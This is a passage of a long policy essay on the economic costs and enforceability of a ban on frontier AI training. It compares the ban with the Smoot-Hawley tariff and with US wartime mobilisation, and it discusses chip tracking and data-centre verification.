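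Slow trials don't by themselves reduce the harm from a pause. If AI would have discovered a drug in 2030 and trials take ten years, a two-year pause delays the drug from 2040 to 2042, and the people who die in between still go without it. The pause does no harm if trials are the only bottleneck. Laboratories might already have more promising drugs than they can test, in which case an AI that suggested more wouldn't get treatments to patients any sooner.

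Exemptions could preserve some of the benefits. MIRI's draft agreement would allow narrow medical systems, which can be very useful. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes in hours, a task that used to take months, according to AI Frontiers. But a general model might read the whole medical literature, suggest a cause for a disease, and design an experiment to test it. Nobody knows how much of that work narrow tools could do, or therefore how many of the lives in these calculations an exemption would save.

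Researchers could also extend lives without superintelligence. One reader complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but had not estimated the chance that other research would produce a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would make a long wait more reasonable. He calculates that if ageing slowed by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. But he replied that progress has been slow so far. Some readers suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought it might already work but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up.

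### The weight of future people

The calculations so far count only people alive today. If superintelligence killed everyone, it would also prevent later generations from being born, so anyone who cares about them should wait longer. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out and says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explained that he thinks it is useful to work out what follows from different moral views, and that several of his earlier papers had started from the interests of future generations. A critic replied that the paper often states its conclusions as though they held on any moral view.

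Even modest concern for future people changes the result a great deal. Suppose people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make human survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they could wait nearly eleven years instead of eight months under Bostrom's formula for life expectancy. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 18.6%.

Readers disagreed about whether people care that much. One argued that governments plan far ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. Another answered that birth rates are falling, that nearly all political debate is about people alive today, and that ordinary people care more about their living family than about distant descendants. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on climate change and nuclear waste than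 on amenities for the present population. Parents and grandparents might still want a longer wait for the sake of children alive now. Bostrom thinks this effect roughly cancels out, because children also have parents and grandparents whom they want to save.

Barnett rejects the assumption that the future has to be human. He expects most future relationships, discoveries and joys to belong to digital minds. He compares people who equate the end of humanity with the end of the world to hunter-gatherers who thought the world would end with their way of life. He would still regard it as a terrible tragedy if AI turned violently against people, but he predicts peaceful coexistence. In another exchange, someone argued that anyone who cares about digital minds also has a reason to pause, because developers could use the time to learn how to make those minds cooperative. Barnett answered that extra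 time does not guarantee better AI, and that a pause would make people alive now wait longer for cures.

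## Comparing a ban with the Smoot-Hawley tariff

Governments have never banned anything quite like frontier training, so people arguing over the cost compare a ban with expensive policies of other kinds. One participant in the 2025 forum exchange thought it fair to say that the Smoot-Hawley tariff tanked the global economy, and grouped some of Trump's tariff plans with it. Most economic historians think the tariff itself did fairly little damage to the American economy, although popular accounts still blame it for the Great Depression, which deepened soon after the US Congress passed the tariff in June 1930.

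### What the Tariff Act of 1930 did

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. In his 1928 presidential campaign, Herbert Hoover promised higher tariffs on farm products to help American farmers, who had struggled for most of the decade. Once Congress began revising tariff law, manufacturers asked for protection too, and legislators traded votes to get it for them. Senator Reed Smoot and Representative Willis Hawley sponsored the bill, and Hoover signed it on 17 June 1930.

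The Smoot-Hawley act raised the duty on 890 of the 3,295 taxed items it covered, lowered it on 235 and left the rest unchanged, according to *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* by the economist Douglas Irwin (2017). The average duty on taxed imports rose by about six percentage points. Congress had raised it by more than twice as much in 1922, and the economy recovered from a recession afterwards.

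Falling prices then made the duties heavier. About two-thirds of taxed imports carried a duty that was partly or wholly a fixed sum per unit. A duty of 40 cents is 40% of the price of a $1 product, but 80% if the price drops to 50 cents. American import prices fell by about half between 1929 and 1932, and the average duty on taxed imports rose from 40% to 59%. Irwin attributes a third of that rise to the act and two-thirds to falling prices. He thinks prices would almost certainly have fallen without the act.

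### How much of the fall in imports it caused

The Smoot-Hawley Act raised the duty from 40% to 46%, so the price to American buyers of a foreign product that cost $1 before tax rose from $1.40 to $1.46, or only about 4%. Two-thirds of imports, including coffee, silk and rubber, were duty-free.

These untaxed goods let historians separate the tariff's effect on imports from the slump's. Irwin compared the three months after the act took effect with the three months before, leaving out June 1930, when merchants rushed goods through customs. Taxed imports fell by 34% and untaxed imports by 14%. He attributes the difference to the new duties, which implies that they cut total imports by about 7%. According to a Cato Institute review, he put the fall in untaxed imports at 21% in his earlier book, *Peddling Protectionism*. That would reduce the tariff's effect to about 4% of total imports.

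Over the next two years the volume of imports fell by about 40%. Irwin (1996), in *The Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, attributed nearly a quarter of this fall to the act and falling prices together. By 2017 his rough estimate of their combined share was about half, with 7 percentage points due to the act and 15 to falling prices. The estimate depends on how strongly buyers respond to higher import prices, which is hard to measure during a depression.

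Mitchener and Pedemonte (2026), in *The Price of Protection*, used monthly records of 73 products to measure that reaction. They found that each extra percentage point of duty cut imports of a product by about 4%. Foreign sellers lowered their prices for only a couple of months, so Americans paid nearly all of the tax. The value of US imports fell by 37% in the act's first year, and they estimate it would have fallen by about 27% without the act. They attribute more of the fall to the tariff than Irwin's first estimate did, but most of it still came from other causes, mainly that Americans were getting poorer and buying less of everything.

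### Retaliation against American exports

Foreign governments had warned Congress while it was debating the bill. Canada, the largest buyer of American goods, retaliated as soon as it passed, with new duties on 16 products that made up nearly a third of US exports to Canada. Irwin retells an example from Cordell Hull, a congressman who opposed the bill. The United States raised its duty on eggs from 8 to 10 cents a dozen, and Canada raised its own from 3 to 10 cents. Between 1929 and 1932, Canadian egg sales to the United States fell by about 5,000 dozen, while American sales to Canada fell by about 906,000 dozen.

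Canadian voters then elected a government that raised tariffs further. Spain and Italy put heavy duties on American cars, and US car exports to Spain fell by 94% in three years. Britain and Germany mostly did not retaliate directly.

Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke (2021), in *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War*, used quarterly trade data for 99 countries and colonies to estimate the damage. They controlled for the fall in each country's total imports, so that the general slump would not be counted as retaliation. American exports to countries that retaliated fell by an extra 28% to 33%. Exports to countries that had only protested fell by 15% to 22%, which suggests some of them retaliated unofficially.

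The retaliators accounted for 38% of American trade and the other protesters for 43%. If their shares of American exports were similar, these estimates imply that the trade war cut US exports by about a fifth. Exports were 5% of GDP in 1929, so American producers lost foreign sales worth about 1% of GDP. They could have sold some of those goods elsewhere, and a Cato Institute summary of the research describes the effect on American welfare as "very small and mixed". But in such calculations economists normally assume that workers who lose export jobs find others, which was very hard in 1931.

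### What it did to output

American GDP fell by 25% between 1929 and 1932. Taxed imports were only 1.4% of GDP in 1929, and Irwin finds it hard to believe that slightly higher duties on them could have caused so large a fall.

Mitchener and Pedemonte put the loss of welfare at about 0.2% of GDP, or as little as 0.02% if the government returned the tariff revenue to the public. Bond (2012) calculates that the act lowered productivity by 0.5% between 1930 and 1933. The economists Mario Crucini and James Kahn give the highest of these estimates, a 2% fall in GDP. In their model, tariffs make machinery and materials more expensive, so firms invest less, and foreign retaliation adds to the harm. Barry Eichengreen, who later helped propose the hardwired pause, argued in 1989 that the effect was small and probably positive, because a tariff can shift spending towards goods made at home.

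Unlike the majority, the economist Allan Meltzer argued that the act turned a recession into a depression. He said it drew gold out of other countries, spread falling prices around the world and hurt farm exports, which brought down rural banks. Irwin answers that farm prices had started to fall a year before the act, and that farm foreclosures were no more common in 1930 and 1931 than in the late 1920s. Most historians blame the Depression on bank failures and on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which allowed the money supply to shrink by a third.

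Econlib (2011), reviewing *Peddling Protectionism*, credits Irwin with showing that the evidence linking the tariff to falls in the stock market is quite weak, though some writers also blame the tariff for them.

### The two-thirds fall in world trade

The quantity of goods traded worldwide fell by 26% between 1929 and 1933. The two-thirds fall in world trade often blamed on the tariff is measured in money, so it also includes the collapse in prices. If prices also halved, as American import prices did, a 26% fall in quantity would reduce the value of trade by 63%.

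Irwin cites an estimate that trade barriers caused nearly half of the 26% fall. The estimate covers all countries' barriers, and many governments raised theirs after a large Austrian bank failed in 1931 and Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold. Smoot-Hawley encouraged some of them, but Irwin thinks the currency crisis did far more damage to trade policy.

The Smoot-Hawley tariff clearly had some effect on trade, because in the first months trade in taxed goods fell much further than trade in untaxed goods. The American Prospect (2018) cites the trade historian Alfred Eckes, who found that the two declined equally, which may be roughly true over the whole slump.

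### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Trump's tariffs were a larger shock than Smoot-Hawley by some measures. The average duty on all imports, including untaxed ones, rose from 12.1% to 18.1% in 1930, on Mitchener and Pedemonte's figures. The American average was below 3% at the start of 2025. In September, the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, put it at 17.9%, the highest since 1934, according to PYMNTS's *American Consumers Facing Highest Tariff Rate in 90 Years* (2025). Imports are also about three times as large a share of the economy as in 1929.

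The S&P 500 fell by about 12% within four trading days of Trump announcing the main tariffs on 2 April 2025. On 9 April he suspended most of the increases for 90 days, and the index rose by 9.5% that day. It returned to its pre-announcement level by early May and reached a record in late June. The fall met the commenter's definition of tanking the economy, a drop of more than 10%, but by the same measure the economy recovered within about a month.

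Output changed much less. Fortune (2026) reports that the American economy grew by 2.1% in 2025, down from 2.8% in 2024 but roughly what official forecasters had expected before the tariffs. Growth alone is a poor guide, because the AI investment boom may have hidden some of the harm. Researchers cited by Kommersant in November 2026 estimated that growth in 2025 was 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been without the new tariffs. They expected growth in 2026 to be 0.22 points higher than without them, as the economy recovered. On those figures, the tariffs would leave output only about 0.1% lower at the end of 2026.

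The Supreme Court helped this recovery by striking down many of the tariffs in February 2026, which cut the average rate from 14.3% to 7.3%. The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* reports that Trump replaced some of them and announced plans for more in late November. York and Durante, of the conservative-leaning Tax Foundation, forecast that the tariffs in force or scheduled by September will reduce GDP by 0.4% in the long run.

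Early forecasts of the 2025 tariffs' effects were somewhat too gloomy. The Budget Lab expected the tariffs to raise consumer prices by 1.7%, but later estimated 0.5% to 1% (Pinner 2026, *US Tariffs Hiked Consumer Prices By 0.5% To 1%, Report Says*). It also expected them to reduce growth in 2025 by 0.5 points, compared with the 0.3 points Kommersant reported. Forecasts of a ban's effects could also be too gloomy or too optimistic.

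### A tariff and a ban side by side

A tariff makes many goods slightly more expensive, while a ban stops one activity almost completely. On Irwin's figures, the 1930 act soon cut taxed imports by about a fifth, or 0.3% of GDP. A pause was estimated earlier to cut investment by about 1% of GDP, counting imported equipment, but most of the estimated loss came from households spending less after share prices fell. Smoot-Hawley is little help in judging that effect on spending, since nobody has shown that the tariff changed share prices much.

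A ban could harm firms outside the AI industry less than a tariff would. A steel tariff raises manufacturers' costs, but they could keep using existing AI models under a ban on training, perhaps at lower prices.

Retaliation would also work differently. Canada taxed American eggs because the United States had taxed Canadian ones. Governments that adopted a ban together would have no such reason to retaliate against each other. Each new country that joined would make the ban more effective, whereas each country that copied the American tariff made the damage worse. If the United States banned training alone, its rivals would gain more by taking its AI customers than by punishing its exporters.

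Countries that supply the AI industry would suffer even under an agreement. Cuba's economy depended largely on selling sugar to the United States, and Irwin cites an estimate that the higher sugar duty reduced its national income by 10% between 1929 and 1933. The economic crisis helped bring down its government. Taiwan and South Korea sell a much wider range of goods than Cuba did, but they could lose far more from a ban, relative to their size, than the United States would.

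The domestic political incentives for a ban are almost the reverse of those for a tariff. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1935 that tariffs were easy to pass because a few producers gained a lot while millions of buyers each lost a little. Under a ban, a few companies and their shareholders would lose a lot, while any reduction in danger would be spread over everyone. By Schattschneider's reasoning, a ban would be much harder to pass than a tariff, even if the ban did less economic harm.

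Markets recovered quickly in April 2025 after the government changed its policy. An importer can place a new order as soon as a duty falls, but a laboratory that has dismissed its researchers and cancelled its data centres would need much longer to start again. Lowering a tariff doesn't always undo its effects either. Congress let the president negotiate lower duties from 1934, but foreign barriers stayed up and world trade had not regained its 1929 peak by the end of the decade.

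Smoot-Hawley did little for the farmers it was meant to help, because the United States exported more of most crops than it imported. But tariffs do raise revenue. York and Durante expect the recent tariffs to raise $1.5 trillion over ten years, before accounting for how much they shrink the economy. A ban would raise no revenue, so its supporters can justify its cost only by how much it reduces the danger.

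### What this implies for the cost of a ban

Someone who calls a ban "as bad as Smoot-Hawley" could mean a loss of about 0.2% of GDP, if they are referring to the tariff alone, or 25%, if they are referring to the Depression. The earlier estimates for a pause, a first-year fall in American output of 1.3% to 2.6%, are higher than most estimates for the tariff and about a tenth or less of the loss in the Depression.

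The Smoot-Hawley tariff probably didn't severely damage the economy, so critics can't use it to show that a ban would. Supporters can't use the tariff's small effect to show that a ban would do little harm either, because taxed imports were a tiny part of the economy in 1929, while AI companies now account for a large share of the stock market.

The Depression may be a better warning than the tariff, because a ban could lead to bank failures like those of the 1930s if lenders had put too much money into data centres. The tariff taxed imports such as eggs and sugar, so it offers very little evidence about that risk.

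## Comparing a ban with wartime mobilisation

Supporters of a ban prefer a comparison with the Second World War. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the Allies drafted soldiers, rationed food and building materials, and taxed and borrowed heavily to stop the Axis powers. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, and Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost at about $341 billion in 1942 dollars, or $6 trillion today. That is a common estimate for the United States alone, so the Allies together spent much more. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who thinks the world could never restrict AI research must believe countries could not come to care "even 1 percent as much" as they cared about winning the war.

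Wartime mobilisation is strong evidence that societies can make enormous sacrifices, but weaker evidence that they would choose to do so to prevent superintelligence.

### What the war cost Americans

The United States spent about 1.5% of its output on the military in 1939 and about 10% in 1941, although it did not enter the Second World War until that December. The share was about 37% from 1943 to 1945.

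Taxes paid for a little under half of the war. The number of Americans who paid income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and the top rate reached 94%. The government borrowed most of the rest. Its annual deficit never exceeded $3.5 billion in the 1930s but reached $55 billion in 1943, according to the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation. Officials also controlled prices and rationed sugar, coffee, meat, butter, tyres and petrol. About 400,000 Americans in the armed forces died.

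A halt to AI would at first cost far less than the war did. The United States spent around $300 billion on the war, almost a year and a half of national output at the time. The same share of today's economy would be about $46 trillion, and 1% of that is $460 billion. That falls within the earlier estimates of $410 billion to $820 billion for the first year of a pause, so the book's 1% is roughly right for the immediate loss. If the war's cost is adjusted only for inflation, 1% of it is $60 billion, far below those estimates.

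But the war lasted less than four years for the United States, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that could last decades. Suppose a twenty-year ban held growth at 2% when AI would have raised it to 2.5%, as the OECD estimates. The income lost over those twenty years would add up to about 1.4 years of today's output, nearly as much as the war cost. If AI would have raised growth to 3.5%, as Goldman Sachs expects, the loss would be about 4.5 years of output, three times the war's cost. People could still use existing models, which would reduce these losses. Incomes would also still grow every year, whereas wartime governments took money and goods that people already had. Even so, a long ban is clearly cheaper than the war only if AI would have added little to growth.

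### The end of civilian car production

In 1941, American factories made almost 4 million cars. The government then stopped civilian production, and manufacturers built almost none between February 1942 and the summer of 1945. The government had closed a major industry's main market within weeks, and a ban would stop frontier AI training just as abruptly.

People kept driving the cars they had, much as they would keep using existing models under a ban. But the government paid carmakers to build tanks, trucks and bombers, and people expected car production to resume after the war. Under MIRI's draft agreement, nobody would replace the laboratories as buyers of new training chips. The hardwired pause resembles the car order more closely, because chip makers would switch to inference-only chips. However, their customers would have to pay for those chips without a war budget.

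### Whether civilians became better off

Official figures seem to show that civilians gave up very little during the war. Unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, and consumer spending, adjusted for prices, was slightly higher in 1944 than in 1941. If those figures are right, a society can make a huge military effort and keep its standard of living.

The economist Robert Higgs thinks they are misleading. *Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs 1992) argues that consumers' well-being deteriorated during the war and that real prosperity returned only afterwards. The government ran a command economy, so prices no longer reflected what people wanted or could get. If a butcher sold fattier meat at the legal price, the price index didn't change but the customer was worse off. A family that wanted a new car in 1943 could not buy one at any official price. Low unemployment partly reflected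 the draft, since the armed forces had 12 million members by 1945, more than the 8 million Americans who had been unemployed in 1940.

Americans on average ate somewhat more during the Second World War than before it. Many poor families gained, because people who had been out of work in 1939 had wages by 1943. Some accounts exaggerate the hardship. *World War AI* (Hunt, 2025), an essay on the investment website Epsilon Theory, attributes rationing to a failure to distribute enough food to prevent widespread hunger.

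Economists also disagree about how much the war helped the economy. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) points out that manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941, before the United States entered the war. Output rose further during the war, but so did the labour and machinery that factories used. The economic historian Alexander Field, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Was World War II good for the American economy?* (2011), thinks employment and productivity would probably have been higher in 1942 without the war. Housebuilding had grown strongly until 1941, and he expects it would have kept growing in peacetime.

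The wartime spending also left little that was useful to civilians. *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (Higgs, 2004) reports that net government investment was $99.4 billion from 1942 to 1945, while net private investment was minus $6.2 billion, meaning that private buildings and machines wore out faster than their owners replaced them. Higgs argues that most of the government's investment had little value beyond helping to win the war. Studies reviewed on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, found little long-run effect on the places that received the war money. Data centres would probably keep more of their value under a ban than the wartime investments did, because companies could use them to run existing models.

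If Higgs is right, voters accepted a real loss of comfort for several years rather than enjoying a wartime boom, which makes the war stronger evidence for what Yudkowsky and Soares say about sacrifice.

### Why mobilisation and a ban affect demand differently

Wartime mobilisation increased demand. The government placed vast orders for goods such as ships, which created jobs, and workers spent their wages in local shops. This quickly brought a depressed economy to full employment. A ban would reduce demand by cancelling orders for chips and buildings, and the fall in share prices would make households spend less. The war therefore shows that people will give up a lot, but not that an economy can lose a major source of demand without a recession.

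Some supporters of a halt accept this. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* attributes 20% to 40% of US growth in 2025 to AI investment and predicts that a moratorium would cause a severe correction and probably a recession. It argues that the country would survive this, and that waiting would make a halt harder because companies are borrowing more and more to build data centres.

A government could replace the lost demand by cutting taxes or building something else, such as power lines. This would cost up to $820 billion in the first year, on the higher of the earlier estimates. But federal debt is already about as large as the economy, as it was at the end of the war. In 1940 it was less than half the size of the economy. During the war the central bank held the interest rate on long-term government bonds at about 2.5%, half the rate investors have recently demanded.

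Large companies also had a reason to support mobilisation, since it guaranteed work for carmakers and steelmakers. By contrast, a ban would make the country's most valuable companies lose their most promising product.

### A threat that people disagree about

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments would join a ban if they believed the book, because leaders would have no reason to build a superintelligence they expected to kill them and their children. They grant that a state might take the risk if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the evidence rules out such favourable odds, but leave open whether leaders will come to agree.

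The argument about willingness to accept a ban depends almost entirely on persuasion. Americans in 1942 already knew that Japan had an air force. The danger from superintelligence is a prediction about machines that don't exist, and experts who take it seriously put the probability of disaster anywhere from a few per cent to near certainty.

The book claims that the Allies took on the burdens of war "without much argument", but in August 1941, when Germany controlled most of Europe, the US House of Representatives voted by a margin of one to extend the service of drafted soldiers. Americans agreed on full mobilisation only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. Yudkowsky and Soares caution that superintelligence might give no such warning in time. If they are right, governments would have to act on a forecast, which the United States did only in part before Pearl Harbor.

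US military spending rose to 10% of output in 1941, which gives some support to advocates of a pause. The country spent that much before it was attacked, when many voters still hoped to stay out of the war, and the share is several times the estimated first-year loss from a pause. But Americans could see what was happening in Europe, and the spending created jobs.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in Reason, turns the comparison against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that enforcing a ban would put society on a permanent wartime footing. Yudkowsky and Soares would have governments bomb an illegal data centre as a last resort, even if its owner had nuclear weapons. Estimates so far of the cost of a halt assume that no such strike is needed. If enforcement led to a war between nuclear powers, comparing wartime mobilisation with only the cheapest outcome of a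 treaty would be badly misleading.

### What happened when the war spending stopped

Economically, a ban is more like the end of the war than the start, because the government suddenly cancelled a huge amount of work when the war ended. Defence spending fell from about $83 billion in the budget year ending in June 1945 to $43 billion the next year and $13 billion the year after.

| Year | Defence spending as a share of output (budget years) | Change in output, adjusted for prices | Unemployment |
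|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 37% | +8% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 37% | −1% | 1.9% |
| 1946 | 19% | −12% | 3.9% |
| 1947 | 5% | −1% | 3.9% |
| 1948 | 3.5% | +4% | 3.8% |

The first-year fall equalled about 18% of output. If a ban cancelled all of the roughly $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, the fall would be about 2.3% of output, an eighth as much.

Government economists had forecast about 8 million unemployed by the spring of 1946, but the actual number was below 3 million. According to VoxEU, followers of the economist John Maynard Keynes expected lower government spending to reduce incomes, and therefore consumer spending and investment. Instead, consumer spending grew by about 12% in 1946 after inflation, and private investment almost tripled in money terms.

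Recorded output fell after the war by almost as much as in the worst year of the Depression, yet few people who wanted a job lacked one. Millions of soldiers went to college on government grants or took some time off. Many women left their jobs, some because employers dismissed them to make room for returning men, and factories cut overtime. The figures also count a tank at what the government paid for it, so recorded output fell when tank production stopped, even though households lost nothing they used. When price controls ended in 1946, prices jumped, which made the fall in output look larger than it was.

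This is encouraging for supporters of a ban because it suggests that workers and materials can move to other uses quickly, as Yglesias expects them to after an AI slowdown. American share prices fell by about a quarter between May and October 1946, almost as far as McCluskey predicts for a pause, but no depression followed.

But the economy of 1945 was unusually well prepared. Households had saved around a fifth of their income during the war, mostly in bank deposits and government bonds that would keep their value if a company failed. They had also waited years for cars and houses. Field observed that housebuilding resumed in 1946 where it had stopped in 1941. Today's households save a much smaller part of their income, and many hold their wealth in shares that a ban would hit. They own far more stock relative to their income than households did in 1946, so a similar fall in share prices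 would reduce their spending more. Unmet demand for housing could still employ some of the builders.

Some economists give less weight to wartime savings. They argue that households kept most of their bonds and saved less of their new income, while companies invested because they no longer feared hostile government policies. This explanation does little to help the case for a ban either. After the war the government was withdrawing from the economy, whereas a ban with no end date would leave technology companies unsure what the government might prohibit next.

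The government also eased the transition in 1945 by lowering taxes and compensating companies for cancelled war contracts, so lenders did not have to bear the loss. A ban could include similar compensation for unfinished data centres, but taxpayers would then bear some of the cost that the earlier estimates assign to investors. Controls helped to limit inflation until mid-1946. Once they ended, consumer prices rose by about 18% over the year. According to American Heritage, inflation and labour unrest troubled the country after the war while politicians were under intense pressure to remove the controls. More than 4 million workers went on strike in 1946.

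### The AI boom as a war effort

Others compare the war with building AI rather than with stopping it. Hunt argues that the data-centre boom is taking labour, capital and energy from everyone else, as the war did. He puts American war spending at $296 billion, or about $4 trillion in today's money, and says that companies plan to spend $4 trillion to $5 trillion on AI in the United States over the next four years.

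His conversion of $296 billion to $4 trillion is out of date. It would have been about right in 2011, but consumer prices have now risen eighteen- to twentyfold since the war, so the sum is worth between $5 trillion and $6 trillion today.

His forecast for AI is plausible but high. Spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft is due to rise from $725 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027. The four companies would spend about $3.7 trillion from 2026 to 2029 if spending then stayed at $1 trillion a year, or about $5 trillion if it kept growing at the same pace. These totals are a rough guide to American AI spending, and investment could fall instead, as Capital Economics expects.

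Hunt says this spending is "only" about 15% of US GDP, compared with 37% for the war effort in 1943, but he divides four years of AI spending by one year of GDP. The figures below use one year of each.

| Spending | Share of US output in that year |
|---|---|
| The military in 1943 | 37% |
| AI, with Hunt's $4–5 trillion spread evenly over four years | 3–4% |
| All planned investment by the four companies in 2026 | 2.3% |
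| Their expected investment in 2027 | about 3% |

AI companies would have to spend almost $12 trillion a year to match the war's share of output. The boom still affects other businesses, because its demand is concentrated on a few things, such as electricians, memory chips and power. Hunt estimates that data centres will use 22% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4.4% in 2023, and says the country cannot possibly build enough power stations for them and the rest of the economy. His figures imply that total electricity use would grow by about 5% a year, which is about twice the rate he considers normal but slower than American growth through the 1950s and 1960s.

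Hunt expects the AI boom to create no net new jobs, which he sees as the one large difference from the war. If he is right, a ban would put relatively few people out of work while freeing electricity and capital for other businesses, much as demobilisation freed steel and factories for civilian use. But he also reports that technology spending accounted for almost half of US growth in the first half of 2025. If a ban cut that spending, other businesses might not make up for the loss quickly.

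## Judging whether a ban could be agreed and enforced

The estimates so far assume that a ban would work once governments had adopted it. If it collapsed, they would have paid much of the cost for little of the benefit, because share prices fall when a ban begins, whether or not it lasts. In McCluskey's model, the immediate fall in the S&P 500 is almost as large for a one-year pause as for a four-year one. A ban that collapsed after a year would still cost less in forgone growth than one that lasted.

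Suppose a lasting ban costs $2 trillion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, while a ban that collapses early costs $1 trillion and lowers it by half a point. Each point costs $500 billion if the ban lasts and $2 trillion if it collapses. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected cost is $1.5 trillion for an expected reduction of 2.25 points. That is about $670 billion a point, a third more than an estimate that assumes the ban will last. These figures are invented, but any estimate of a ban's value needs to account for the chance that it fails.

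If most developers stopped while one government carried on in secret, the result could be worse than if the ban collapsed altogether. The world would lose the benefits of further development, and the least cautious developer would take the lead.

### Control of new chips

New chips are the easiest thing to control, because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. According to an article in Mint, shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a secret sale would be difficult.

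Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, write in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory AI chips need. They think governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production altogether if tracking failed. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now.

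China has come closest to making chips without foreign help. William Fithian, one of the hardwired-pause authors, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

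This concentration helps only if the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea are willing to restrict some of their most successful exporters. Fithian concedes that these governments could slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but would find it much harder to stop it. The plan therefore needs China's consent as well as control of its suppliers.

### Registration of existing chips

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of that computing power, so a government could register most of the world's supply by dealing with five American companies. Fithian expects the other owners to leave records too, because a business that buys $10 million of computers will normally report the purchase to the tax authorities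 to claim a large deduction.

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal, co-wrote the hardwired-pause paper and runs Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI. If he is right, chips equal to about 20,000 H100s would remain outside government control. Even with all of them in one place, repeating the training of GPT-6 Astra would take at least 20 months at today's efficiency.

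Public information falls far short of 99.9%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 78% of the world's AI computing power to the companies that own it, but identified the buildings for only 15% of it, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think chips equal to roughly a million H100s may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. With that many chips in one place, a developer could repeat Astra's training within weeks. A government should do much better than Epoch because it has customs files, tax records and intelligence agencies. Krueger's figure is still a forecast, however.

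Fithian's own numbers are easier to defend. He estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, and about half of the computing it used that year went to research and development. If each chip used for Astra did the work of one to two and a half H100s, the run took 11% to 29% of the research and development half. That share is plausible, since most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. However, this doesn't confirm the estimate, and if Astra needed fewer chips, cheating would be easier than Fithian thinks.

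He also told Nautilus that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI. Epoch's count for Chinese companies is equivalent to 1.12 million H100s, below even the low end of its range for OpenAI, 1.25 million. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the Chinese count excludes smuggled chips and that Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. About 600,000 such chips would close the gap with Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates demand instead, including 50,000 H100s for business use and 30,000 for the recommendation systems of apps and online shops. These amounts seem to imply a smaller Chinese total than Epoch's, so Fithian was probably right, at least for the end of 2025.

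The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, though. On his figures and Epoch's, a run the size of Astra's would need between a tenth and a quarter of China's chips. To cheat, the Chinese government would have to divert that share without anybody noticing, which would be hard but far easier than building a second OpenAI.

### Verification that chips are not training

Once a data centre is on the register, inspectors have to check that its chips are running finished models and not training new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten list on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic as ways to do this. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work. If a company declares that its chips answered ten million customer questions in a day, inspectors could rerun a sample of them through the same model. If the answers match, and the declared work accounts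 for nearly all of the chips' time and electricity, the chips had little capacity left for training.

Nobody seems to have made this kind of verification work well enough yet. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says its author would be confident if inspectors could account for more than 95% of a chip's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes, or almost completely prevent it from hiding data in its answers. The author knew of no demonstration of any of these. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) urged the US government to help build a fully verifiable data centre and to fund prizes for verification technology, which also suggests that the technology is not ready.

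Fithian accepts that verification tools need more time but argues that crude ones will do at first, because a cheat would have to spend months passing off more than 100,000 chips as serving customers. He thinks this would be harder than cheating on a smaller scale.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett writes that if inspectors could not trust their instruments, governments could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm that they were off. Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who argues against a pause. He admits that this would sacrifice the economic benefits of inference. The estimates of a pause's cost assume that existing chatbots keep running, so they could be much too low if verification failed.

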